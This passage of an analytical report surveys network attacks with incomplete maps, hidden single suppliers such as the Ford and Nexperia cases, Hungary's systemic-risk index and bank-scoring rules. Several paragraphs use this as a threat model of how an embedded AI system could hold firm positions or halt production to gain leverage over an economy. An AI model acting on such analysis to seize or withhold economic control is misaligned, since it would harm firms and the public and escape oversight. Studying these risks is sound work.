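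### A rough idea of who is big

To study noisy rankings, Gallos, Cohen and colleagues (2005), in *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, made a node's chance of removal depend on its degree *k*:

chance of removal = k^α / (sum of k^α over all nodes)

Here α measures how well the attacker can tell hubs from other nodes. When α is 0, the attacker is equally likely to remove any node, as in random failure. When α is 1, the attacker is 100 times as likely to remove a node with 100 links as a node with one. When α is very large, the attack is nearly perfect, and the nodes with the most links are removed first.

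For scale-free networks with an exponent of 2.5, the breakdown threshold fell from about 100% at α = 0 to about 25% at α = 1. An attacker at α = 1 is still poorly informed, since only about one removal in five hits the best-connected 1% of nodes. With all the hubs known, the threshold was about 7%. That is higher than the 1.8% the whole-number rule gave earlier for the same exponent, so the table applies Gallos and colleagues' equation to the million-node example with whole-number degrees.

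| α | Odds of picking a node with 100 links over a node with one | Breakdown threshold | Nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 99% | 990,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 37% | 370,000 |
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 to 1 | 4% | 42,000 |
| Perfect attack | | 1.8% | 18,000 |

A little knowledge closes most of the gap between random failure and a perfect attack. But an attacker at an α of 1 still needs nearly eight times as many nodes as one with a full list of degrees, which is a large difference if each node is a position someone has to obtain.

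The exponent α can also combine the attacker's knowledge with how well the hubs are protected. Gallos and colleagues suggest that a university's main routers might be out of service only a tenth as often as its ordinary machines, which corresponds to an α of about −0.5. If hubs are harder to remove in proportion to their number of links, an attacker whose knowledge alone would give an α of 1 does no better than chance. Similarly, an AI developer can easily identify a large bank, but this helps little if large banks are also much slower to give an AI system real authority.

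### Asking for a neighbour

It is possible to find hubs without knowing any node's degree. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, by Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, proposed picking a random node, then vaccinating a random neighbour of that node. The method works because a node with many links is a neighbour of many others.

In a star with one centre linked to nine leaves, the average degree is 1.8, and a random pick finds the centre one time in ten. The neighbour method finds the centre nine times in ten, because it is every leaf's only neighbour. In a network with randomly placed links, the neighbour's expected degree is the ratio κ from the earlier threshold formula, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. For the star, κ is 9 divided by 1.8, or 5. The method does better than that, with an expected degree of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, because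 the leaves all link to the centre instead of linking at random.

For scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that the method lowers the threshold from nearly 100% to about 25%. Vaccinating only people named by at least two others lowers it further. The method requires many queries, about 0.81 per node at an exponent of 2.5, or 810,000 in a network of a million nodes. Asking each node for more than one neighbour roughly halves that number.

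Other local methods use the same principle. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that vaccinating every node on a random walk along the links works as well as the neighbour method. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) describes a method that uses only local information and is practically as efficient as targeting with a full list.

An AI system that pays a firm's invoices already has the information these methods need, because it can see whom the firm pays. In *Cost-efficient vaccination protocols for network epidemiology*, Holme and Litvak (2017) found that the neighbour method was the most cost-efficient when vaccinating is expensive and gathering information is cheap. Otherwise, methods designed to find the nodes with the most connections using few queries did best.

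### Comparing a few nodes at a time

Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, studied another limited view, in which a team looks at *n* random nodes, removes the one with the most links, and repeats with *n* new ones. This ranges from random failure when *n* is 1 to a perfect attack by degree when *n* is the whole network.

They concluded that looking at about ten nodes at a time works almost as well as knowing the full network. Scale-free networks need somewhat more, and the number needed for a substantial effect grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Simulations on six real networks, including Internet maps and social networks, also showed large gains from looking at about ten nodes at a time. The next table shows the same process applied to two of the earlier examples.

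| Nodes compared before each removal | Threshold, homogeneous network, mean degree four | Threshold, million nodes, exponent 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | about 30% |
| 100 | 36% | about 4% |
| All | 36% | 1.8% |

The conclusion holds for the homogeneous network. In the heavy-tailed network, comparing ten nodes works far better than choosing at random but falls far short of the best result. A random group of ten has only about a 10% chance of including any of the best-connected 1% of nodes, so the attacker wastes most removals on minor nodes.

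Removing 39% of the nodes, with ten inspections for each removal, takes almost four inspections for every node in the network, which is more than a single survey of every node's degree would take. The advantage is that nobody has to collect the results in one place, which suits separate teams working in parallel.

### Wrong links

When an attacker's map has errors in its links, the damage depends on how many more links the hubs have than other nodes. Otsuka and Tsugawa (2019), in *Robustness of network attack strategies against node sampling and link errors*, made faulty maps of four networks by deleting some links at random and adding false ones between random pairs of nodes. They ranked the nodes on each faulty map, then removed the top-ranked nodes from the true network.

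On a provider-level Internet network of 22,963 nodes with very large hubs, the attack was about as effective as with a perfect map, even when the attacker's map lacked 30% of the links and included as many false ones. The errors weakened the attack more on a file-sharing network, on the scale-free growth model and on a network in which nodes link only to others nearby.

If each link has a 30% chance of going unrecorded, a hub with 1,000 links will still have about 700 on the map, far more than an ordinary node. But about a quarter of the time, a node with six links will appear to have no more links than a node with four. False links spread evenly over the network don't hide a hub either, because they add only a little to each node's count.

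Map errors weakened the more sophisticated rankings most. Collective influence, which scores a node by its surroundings, lost its advantage over plain degree when the map had many errors, because its extra precision comes from details that the errors destroy. Betweenness may hold up better. In *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack* (2014), attacks guided by betweenness still damaged homogeneous networks more than attacks guided by degree at moderate error levels. Missing links weakened attacks on those networks much more than the same number of false links.

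### Missing nodes

An attacker can't remove a node that isn't on the map, however many links it has. If a map of the million-node network leaves out 20% of the nodes at random, removing every node on the map is equivalent to 80% of the nodes failing at random. That is below this network's random-failure threshold of about 99%, so the attacker can't destroy the giant component however they rank the known nodes, although what survives would be small.

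Overlooking a single hub can weaken a targeted attack more than overlooking many smaller nodes, depending on the network. In the Internet model in *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, overlooking the largest hub, with 1,458 links, weakened the attack more than overlooking 97 nodes with 10 to 40 links each. In the paper's scale-free growth model, where the largest hub had only 386 links, overlooking 150 medium-sized nodes weakened the attack more than overlooking that hub.

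In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested how missing nodes affect attacks on four criminal networks: a London youth gang, the 'Ndrangheta mafia, a New York cocaine ring and the group behind the Madrid train bombings. They hid a random share of the members, ranked the rest for removal by many methods, and averaged the size of the largest component over the whole sequence of removals. A lower average means a more effective attack. With complete data, the average was 0.11 for the cocaine ring, which has obvious leaders, and 0.33 for the 'Ndrangheta network, which is more decentralised.

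Attacks on all four networks became less effective almost in proportion to the share of members hidden, and Yeung and colleagues conclude that missing 20% can severely impair even the leading methods. Their estimated slope for the 'Ndrangheta network implies that hiding 20% raises the average from 0.33 to about 0.47. Wrong links did much less harm. When every member had up to two wrong links, the average rose by about 0.06 for the cocaine ring and by less than 0.01 for the London gang.

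How the map was sampled also matters. Otsuka and Tsugawa compared random samples of nodes with samples they built by following links outward from a starting point. Attacks based on the random samples were far weaker. On the Internet map, a link-following sample of 30% of the nodes was almost as good as the whole map, because following links tends to find the hubs. An investigator who traces payments from firm to firm will therefore miss fewer important firms than one who surveys firms at random when many don't reply.

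Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, measured the loss by the number of people infected instead of by component size. They simulated epidemics on networks of 1,000 people modelled on a population at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. Without vaccination, the average outbreak reached 58% of the network.

| People vaccinated, by degree | Average outbreak, complete map | Average outbreak, 80% of people missing |
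|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 50% |
| 15% | 11% | 42% |

Even with 80% of people missing from the data, targeting beat random vaccination by a considerable margin. But the larger campaign lost most of its benefit because few known hubs were left to vaccinate.

Once somewhere between 40% and 80% of the data was missing, ranking by degree did worse than versions of the neighbour method in which people could name any of their contacts, including those missing from the data. One version, which added each named contact to the list and kept asking, did at least as well as the same method with a complete list from the start. Targeting by degree had a smaller advantage to lose in networks modelled on a school, which have no large hubs. With 10% vaccinated and 40% missing, it reduced the outbreak by 5 percentage points more than random vaccination did, compared with 13 points in the Colorado Springs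 networks.

### Guessing links and hiding them

An attacker can try to repair a map before using it. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information*, assumed that every node is known but some links are missing. Their algorithm scores each unlinked pair of nodes by their shared neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with few links. It then adds links between the highest-scoring pairs.

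In a small example, the map is missing three of the network's seven links, and removing the node chosen from it leaves the other four nodes connected. The algorithm adds three links to the map, two of them correct. A different node is then chosen from the repaired map, and removing it splits the network.

On artificial scale-free networks, guessing the missing links helped the attacker until about 60% of the links were missing. When fewer than 24% were missing, attacks planned from the repaired map needed fewer removals than attacks planned from the true one. Tests on political blogs, American airports, a food web and jazz musicians showed the same pattern. Tan and colleagues suggest that the added links exaggerate the important nodes. However, the comparison was with a plain ranking by degree, and an attacker with a complete map could use better methods. The attacker also has to know roughly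 how many links are missing, because adding too many makes the attack less effective.

Members of a network can respond by making themselves harder to find. *Remove-One-Attach-Many*, a technique for hiding a leader, cuts the leader's link to one contact and connects that contact to several of the leader's other contacts. Yeung and colleagues found that enough rounds of this made the centralised criminal networks substantially harder to break, but one or two rounds did nothing, and decentralised networks gained almost nothing however many rounds were used. Much of the protection comes from the new links giving members routes that bypass the leader, rather than from concealment.

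Other methods hide groups instead of leaders. *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) proposes rewiring that leaves every node's degree unchanged but misleads software that looks for tightly knit groups. Someone who ranks nodes by degree would get the same ranking as before, but someone looking for the bridges between groups could make serious mistakes.

Deception can also work against an intruder that has to explore as it goes. *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks* (2025) models this as a game in which one player designs a network and hides an object in it, and the other searches from a fixed starting point without a map. In experiments with *Perry* (2025), a system for testing deception in computer networks, false information slowed attackers by an average of 54.5% when they knew part of the layout. Fixed decoys delayed many attackers without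 stopping them, but defences that reacted to signs of intrusion could remove attackers from the network. These results may not carry over to suppliers, which face auditors and contract law if they misreport who their customers are.

### Connectors that nobody notices

Most of the methods in this section look for nodes with many links, and they work because large hubs are hard to hide. They are little help in finding a node that has few links but matters because of where those links lead. In the town of twelve firms, the neighbour method picks the bank 54% of the time and the wholesaler 29%. It picks the haulier only 3% of the time, less than half as often as a random choice would, even though losing the haulier does more harm than losing the wholesaler.

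Missing links make this worse. If each link in the town has a 30% chance of going unrecorded, the bank still has more recorded links than any other firm about 85% of the time. The haulier has only two links, and the chance that both are recorded is 49%. If either is missing, the haulier's measured betweenness falls from 28 to zero, and it looks like an ordinary shop or farm. An algorithm that predicts missing links from shared neighbours can't restore the link between the haulier and the wholesaler, because they have no neighbours in common. It would first propose links between pairs of farms, which share the wholesaler.

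Some local methods can search for bridges without a global map. *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2013) describes a walk that never revisits a node and searches for "bridge hubs", nodes with many links into other communities. But the walk needs links it can follow, and the haulier is not a bridge hub because it has only one link on each side.

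Incomplete information is a modest obstacle in networks with obvious hubs. An AI developer that knew only which firms were largest could place its system far better than by choosing firms at random, although it might need several times as many positions as it would with full information. Firm size is a poor guide to which positions are decisive when a few inconspicuous firms keep the network connected, or when important links go unrecorded, as with suppliers that final customers cannot see.

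## Single suppliers hidden deep in supply chains

A manufacturer's *tier 1* suppliers sell to it directly, tier 2 suppliers sell to tier 1, and so on back to the raw materials. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) reported that Ford had up to ten tiers of suppliers. About 1,400 companies supplied Ford directly from 4,400 sites, and hundreds of thousands more supplied those companies, directly or through others. Carmakers tend to know their tier 1 suppliers well but the rest poorly, because suppliers have been reluctant to reveal whom they buy from.

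A firm that a whole industry needs can therefore go unnoticed. Imagine four carmakers that each buy brake controllers from two suppliers, where no two carmakers share a supplier. The eight suppliers buy their chips from three chipmakers, and each carmaker's two suppliers use different chipmakers. All three chipmakers buy a resin from the same firm.

| Tier | Firms | Links of the best-connected firm | Carmakers left without brake controllers if one firm stops |
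|---|---|---|---|
| 1, brake controllers | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, chips | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, resin | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A carmaker that counts its direct suppliers finds two independent sources. If it asks them where they buy their chips, it again finds two. All the supply routes meet only at the third tier, in a single firm that has fewer links than two of the chipmakers.

The carmaker will also misjudge its risk. Suppose each of its two suppliers has a 2% chance of stopping in any year. If they stopped independently, both would stop in the same year about once every 2,500 years. But if the resin maker also has a 2% chance of stopping, the carmaker will lose both suppliers at least once every 50 years on average.

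Ford learned about this kind of dependence in 2011, when floods in Thailand disrupted one of its tier 2 suppliers and Ford idled worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. That year's disasters in Japan and Thailand also interrupted its supply of black paint, so for a time customers could not get black cars, according to Michel Baudin's blog (2020). Toyota lost production of 800,000 vehicles after the Japanese earthquake and more than 240,000 after the floods.

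### Cheap parts that stop a factory

After the floods, Ford worked with Simchi-Levi's team for three years on a model that removes one supplier site at a time and calculates the damage. It uses two durations. The *time to recover* is how long a site needs to return to full operation, and the *time to survive* is how long Ford could go on without that site before losing any production. In the simplest case,

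lost vehicles = (daily demand × days to recover) − vehicles that stocks and other sources still allow

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a factory fits 1,000 sensors a day, one to each car, and has 5,000 in stock and no other source. Its time to survive is five days. A four-day stoppage at the sensor maker costs it nothing, while a 14-day stoppage costs it 9,000 cars.

Of the 4,534 sites analyzed, 2,773 (61%) would have caused Ford no loss if they had stopped, and 408 (9%) would have caused very high losses. Ford's spending at a site did not correlate with the profit it would lose if the site stopped. Some of the greatest risks came from cheap, standard parts, including a sensor that purchasing staff had given little attention because it cost so little. A two-week stoppage at one of the newly identified high-impact sites would have cost Ford between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5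 billion in revenue. Ford was also monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would have had little effect.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that cheap parts can be so risky because low margins often leave only a few manufacturers, and because a customer that spends little with a supplier can't make it open a second site. Their estimates may be too low, since they model Ford as reacting to every stoppage in the best possible way, and suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover.

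These results suggest that positions that can hurt one company are easy to find. For about 9% of direct supplier sites, losing that one site would do very high damage. But the fact that 408 sites could each hurt Ford doesn't mean that each could hurt an economy. A supplier that refuses to deliver also has to hold out for longer than its customer's stocks last. Payment approvals and delivery schedules can't be stockpiled, however, so a firm that leaves these to an AI system could have a time to survive close to zero unless its staff can take over.

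### A chipmaker divided in two

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap components that control airbags, lighting and other systems in cars. It produced silicon wafers in Europe and sent them to China for assembly and testing. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), the head of its Chinese business said about 70% of its shipments had come from a single Chinese plant. A carmaker that recorded Nexperia as a European supplier would have missed its reliance on that plant.

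In autumn 2025, Dutch authorities took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech. China responded on 4 October by suspending exports of Nexperia's finished chips, and shortages followed immediately, as Jacobs recounts in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. China relaxed the ban about a month later, but by then the two halves of the company had stopped cooperating, and the Dutch headquarters had halted wafer shipments to China, citing unpaid bills. Even after China eased the ban, Maruccia reported in *Geopolitical tensions around Nexperia's chip supply chain* that carmakers' stocks could run out within weeks.

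Reuters' *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the shortage had eased but the dispute had worsened. The Chinese unit had accused headquarters of disabling the office accounts of all employees in China. Headquarters did not deny taking action, but disputed that it had affected production. If production was unaffected, controlling a factory's office software gives much less power over its output than controlling its supply of wafers.

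The two halves had already begun to replace each other. The Chinese unit started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and by March 2026 it was making several of the parent company's simpler chips itself, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). The Dutch side expanded its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech's chairwoman claimed that the Dutch side was spending about $300 million and aimed to have 90% of its capacity outside China by mid-2026, according to The Business Times' *Europe and China’s feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*.

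By August, *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) described the prospect of one supplier with two increasingly separate supply chains. In November, Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had disrupted its business by building a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

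Each half could therefore cause a shortage within weeks, but the other half had partial substitutes within about five months and was well on the way to replacing it within a year. These were simple components, and more specialised ones would probably take longer to replace. Even so, whoever holds such a position can use it only for a limited time, because using it gives everyone else a reason to find an alternative.

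### How far a stoppage spreads

Famous shortages are a biased sample, because a supplier's failure attracts little attention when its customers cope. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) provides a fairer estimate, using 30 years of major natural disasters in the United States. It compares the sales of listed companies that had a supplier in a disaster area with those of companies that did not, while accounting for disasters that hit the companies themselves.

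When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Every dollar of sales that suppliers lost came with $2.40 of lost sales at their customers. Customers' sales did not rebound above normal afterwards, so they seem to have lost those sales for good rather than delayed them. Companies that had no active relationship with the supplier at the time were unaffected, which makes it unlikely that a general drop in demand caused the losses.

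The damage depended on whether the supplier made something hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured this by whether the supplier's goods had a standard market price, how much it spent on research and how many patents it had. Customers suffered significant losses only when a disaster hit one of these specialised suppliers. Those customers' other suppliers then lost sales too, because a factory that lacks one part orders less of the other parts.

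In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) followed the effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake further along the chain. They used a credit-reporting agency's records, which covered about half of all Japanese firms and listed their suppliers and customers.

| Firms outside the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customers of firms that the disaster hit | 3.8 |
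| Suppliers of those firms | 3.1 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The effect faded slowly with each step along the supply chain. A firm two steps from the disaster lost about three-quarters as much as a direct customer. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues, using an economic model fitted to these data, estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without links between the disaster area and other firms, the estimated reduction would have been 0.21 points.

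Supply links thus roughly doubled the damage but did not bring down the economy. A few suppliers could still be decisive, because an earthquake is closer to random failure than to targeted removal, and averages over many ordinary suppliers can hide a few extraordinary ones.

### A risk score for every firm in Hungary

Finding the extraordinary suppliers requires a map of a whole economy. Diem, Borsos and colleagues built one for Hungary in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021), using anonymous value added tax records in which firms report their larger transactions with one another. After they dropped one-off purchases, the 2017 network contained 91,595 firms.

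They then stopped each firm in turn and calculated how much output the network would lose. Their *economic systemic risk index* for a firm is

index = sum over all firms of (the firm's share of total sales × the fraction of its output lost)

An index of 0.05 means that the failure of one firm would affect 5% of the network's output. The model calculates the index by passing the shock along the links in both directions. Suppliers of the failed firm lose a customer, and its customers lose an input. The model repeats this process from firm to firm until the changes become negligible.

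How much a customer suffers depends on whether the missing input is *essential*. A carpenter with half the usual wood can make only half the tables, however many screws are available, but a clothes shop that runs out of jackets can still sell trousers. Diem and colleagues treated physical goods as essential to firms that make physical products. They treated services to those firms, and all inputs to shops and service companies, as non-essential.

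The index also reflects how easily customers can find another supplier, and the model estimates this from the supplier's share of its industry. Suppose a customer gets half of its supply of an essential part from one supplier, whose production falls by 20%. If the customer has no alternative, it loses 10% of its output. If the supplier has only 10% of the market, the model assumes that competitors can fill most of the gap and reduces the loss to 1%.

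With these assumptions, 32 firms, or 0.035% of the total, each had an index of about 0.23. The failure of any one of them would affect almost a quarter of the network's output, while 99.8% of firms would each affect less than 1%. The number of critical firms depends heavily on which inputs count as essential.

| Assumption | Firms with an index above 0.22 | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
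| No input is essential | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Goods are essential to makers of goods (main version) | 32 | 63 | 165 |
| All inputs are essential to makers of goods | 47 | 101 | 258 |
| All inputs are essential to everyone | 128 | 241 | 611 |

The 32 firms have almost the same score because most of them depend on one another. About two-thirds form a core in which the failure of one stops the rest. The others, many of them small, supply this core with something essential. Stopping all 32 would therefore do little more damage than stopping one, and anyone who already held one of these positions would gain little from a second.

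Firm size predicted the index well for most firms, accounting for 90% of its variation on a logarithmic scale. It did not predict the index for the critical firms, whose sizes varied by a factor of about 10,000. Diem and colleagues did not test the number of customers and suppliers on its own, but it improved the prediction very little once they had accounted for size. An extra 100 customers were associated with an index only about 3% higher. A list of large or well-connected firms would therefore miss the small suppliers to the core.

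### Reasons to doubt the 23%

The figure assumes that nobody replaces the failed firm's supplies or its demand, apart from the allowance for market share. The model includes no stocks or repairs, and its firms never look for new partners. Diem and colleagues recommend using the index to rank firms, not to estimate actual losses. Within months, Nexperia's customers and the two halves of the company started doing all the things the model leaves out.

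Market share is also a crude guide to which firms are replaceable. Imports are missing from the data, so a firm that dominates its industry in Hungary looks irreplaceable even if its customers could buy the same product from Austria. The model can also make the opposite error, because it assumes that all firms in an industry category make the same product. If a small firm is the only maker of a particular pigment but its category includes many larger pigment makers, the model treats it as easy to replace. This assumption works worst for suppliers of specialised products, which Barrot and Sauvagnat found the most damaging to lose.

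For an embedded AI, the model's most important assumption is that services are non-essential. Because of this assumption, losing a software supplier can't stop a factory in the main version, and all 32 critical firms make goods or belong to related physical industries. If an AI system ran production at one of these firms and could halt it, it would hold that firm's position in the network. If the firm instead bought AI scheduling from an outside supplier, that supplier would score low however much the firm relied on it.

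### How long a list stays correct

Only 20 of the 32 firms that were critical in 2016 were still critical in 2017. Diem and colleagues could not tell why the others had dropped out, but a firm can lose its importance if a customer in the core finds a second supplier. If the same proportion dropped out each year and none returned, about three of the 32 would be left after five years. Customers can also look for new partners after a shock. In early work on the Japanese earthquake, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new business relationships.

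Later research has made the calculation easier, but it still needs detailed data. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) tested changes to supply links in Hungary and Ecuador, using smaller networks taken from the national ones because recomputing the index for a whole country after every change took too long. *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026) is a software package for computing the index quickly. According to its documentation, applying the index to nationwide networks reveals a small high-risk core, and the results have informed government work on supply chains.

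*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) concludes that nothing simpler, such as a list of firm sizes or a network without its weaker links, can replace the full map. However, the paper uses a reconstructed network, so it can't confirm which real firms are critical. Industry-level maps can't replace the full map either, because two firms in the same industry can affect completely different parts of the economy. When Diem and colleagues compared Hungarian makers of electronic components, 85% of pairs had no type of customer in common.

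Every OECD member except the United States has a value added tax, so tax authorities in most rich countries, but not outsiders, could draw a map like Hungary's.

These results greatly widen the range of how many positions an embedded AI would need. Breaking up Hungary's network would require removing about 9,800 firms, based on the median share that CoreHD had to remove. On Diem and colleagues' assumptions, one well-chosen firm would be enough to affect 23% of output, at least until customers adapted. Without the map, an AI developer whose customers were spread randomly across the economy would need about 2,000 customers for a 50% chance of having at least one of the 32 firms among them, and about 8,200 for a 95% chance.

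## How regulators score the banks whose failure would spread

Bank regulators already rank the members of a real network, the world's financial system. Each November they publish a list of the banks whose failure would harm it most, and those banks must hold extra capital. *Capital* is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses. A bank with assets of €100 billion and debts of €95 billion can lose €5 billion before it owes more than it has.

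### From size to connection

Before 2008, regulators mostly judged each bank on its own, asking whether it had enough capital for the risks it took. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and banks became reluctant to lend to one another because nobody knew who stood to lose. A day later the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover banks' losses on huge amounts of debt. If AIG had failed, those losses would have fallen on the banks.

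In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England, and Robert May, an ecologist, compared banks to species in an ecosystem and to people in an epidemic, where a few "super-spreaders" cause most infections. They argued that a bank's capital should reflect the harm its failure would do to others as well as its own chance of failing.

In *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), Gai and Kapadia had shown how such harm could spread. In their model, banks lend to one another at random, and each divides its lending equally among its borrowers. A lender recovers nothing from a borrower that fails, and the lender fails too if its losses exceed its capital.

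Suppose each bank has lent 20% of its assets to other banks and has capital worth 4.5% of its assets. A bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets if one fails, so it fails too, while a bank with five borrowers loses 4% and survives. As with the breakdown threshold, the outcome depends on an average, here the number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

| Average number of borrowers per bank | Further failures caused by one failure |
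|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Above one, a single failure can grow into a general collapse. At an average of eight borrowers, it usually dies out. But a bank with eight borrowers still fails if two of them do, and if about 1.2% of the banks in a large network of this kind, picked at random, failed at once, nearly all the rest would fail too. Gai and Kapadia found this pattern in their simulations, where contagion in well-connected systems was rare but extremely widespread when it occurred.

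If capital were 7% of assets instead of 4.5%, only banks with one or two borrowers would fail after a single loss, and the average in the table would never exceed 0.84, however many links the banks had.

### When more links help

Whether dense connections are dangerous also depends on the size of the shock. In a hypothetical example, ten banks each have €1 billion of capital, and one fails. Its losses beyond that capital fall on the banks that lent to it. Any lender that fails passes on the losses its capital can't absorb. The table shows how many more banks fail under three arrangements of loans.

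| Loss passed on by the first bank | Ring, each bank borrowing from one other | Every bank borrowing equally from all others | Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5.5 billion | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| €18 billion | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The other nine banks have €9 billion of capital in total. When all ten are linked, they can share any loss smaller than that and survive, but a larger loss ruins them all. If the system is split in two, half its capital can't help absorb a small shock, but half its banks are protected from a large one. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi proved a general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). They showed that dense links make a network stable against small shocks but fragile when shocks exceed a threshold. Counting a bank's links therefore can't show whether it endangers the others or helps absorb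 their losses.

### The Basel score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, describes its method in the chapter *Global systemically important banks*. The method measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, but not how likely the failure is, much as Haldane and May had proposed. It gives five categories equal weight and uses neither of the models above.

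| Category | What supervisors add up for each bank |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on, and debts to, people and firms abroad |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms, debts to financial firms, securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, share and bond issues underwritten, trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale |

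Securities outstanding are the shares, bonds and similar instruments that the bank itself has issued. For each indicator, the score is the bank's share of the total for a sample made up of the world's 75 largest banks and some others:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample)

Scores are in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. A category's score is the average of its indicators, except that two of the four indicators in the substitutability category count half as much as the other two. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

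At the end of 2024, a bank with 3% of the sample total on all three interconnectedness indicators would have had claims of about €339 billion on financial firms, debts of €334 billion to them and €606 billion of securities, based on totals from the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. It would score 300 basis points on each indicator and therefore 300 for the category, which would add 300 ÷ 5 = 60 to its overall score.

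A bank needs a score of 130 to count as a *global systemically important bank*, or G-SIB. Supervisors can add a bank below the cutoff, but the Committee says the bar for overriding the score should be high. Banks above the cutoff fall into *buckets*, each with its own capital surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safer assets count for less.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
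|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

If the bank in the example had 3% of the total in every category, it would score 300 and fall in the second bucket. With €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €15 billion of extra capital. Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty to discourage banks from growing further.

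The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It names the same 29 banks as the year before, according to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). Only two banks changed buckets, with BNP Paribas rising from the second to the third and Japan's MUFG falling from the second to the first. JPMorgan is again alone in the fourth, as Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*. The higher requirements apply from January 2028, but the Federal Reserve sets the surcharge for American banks. In March 2026 it proposed recalibrating its surcharge to match actual systemic risk more closely, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

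Recent changes in banks' scores and buckets were due mainly to complexity rather than interconnectedness. Portfolio.hu reports that complexity had the strongest effect on scores in 2026, and the Financial Stability Board (2025) gave it as the main reason three banks changed bucket the year before.

### Exposures without counterparties

The Committee's reason for scoring interconnectedness is that one firm's distress can reach others through the network of contracts between them. But the three indicators are totals, so they don't show who is on the other side of each contract.

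Suppose two banks each owe €10 billion to each of three lenders. The first bank's lenders each have €50 billion of capital, and the second bank's each have €12.5 billion. If the first bank failed and repaid nothing, each of its lenders would lose a fifth of its capital. If the second bank did the same, each of its lenders would lose four-fifths. Regulators would give both banks the same score if they were otherwise alike.

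*DebtRank*, which Battiston, Puliga and colleagues introduced in *DebtRank: Too Central to Fail?* (2012), does distinguish between them. It gives each bank a level of distress from zero to one, where one means that all its capital is gone. Distress then passes from borrower to lender:

distress added to lender = borrower's distress × (loan / lender's capital)

Neither the fraction in brackets nor a bank's total distress can exceed one. Each bank passes its distress on only once, so losses can't circulate forever around a loop of loans. A bank's DebtRank is the distress it causes in the other banks, weighted by each one's share of the system's economic value.

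Suppose that in the example, each of the three lenders in each group also owes €10 billion to a fourth bank with capital of €40 billion, and that every affected bank holds 5% of the system's value. When the first bank fails, each lender's distress is 0.2. The fourth bank's distress is 3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the DebtRank is 5% × (0.6 + 0.15), or 3.75%. The same steps give 15% for the second bank, four times as much. No lender in either case has lost all its capital, so a model that counts only failures would record no contagion.

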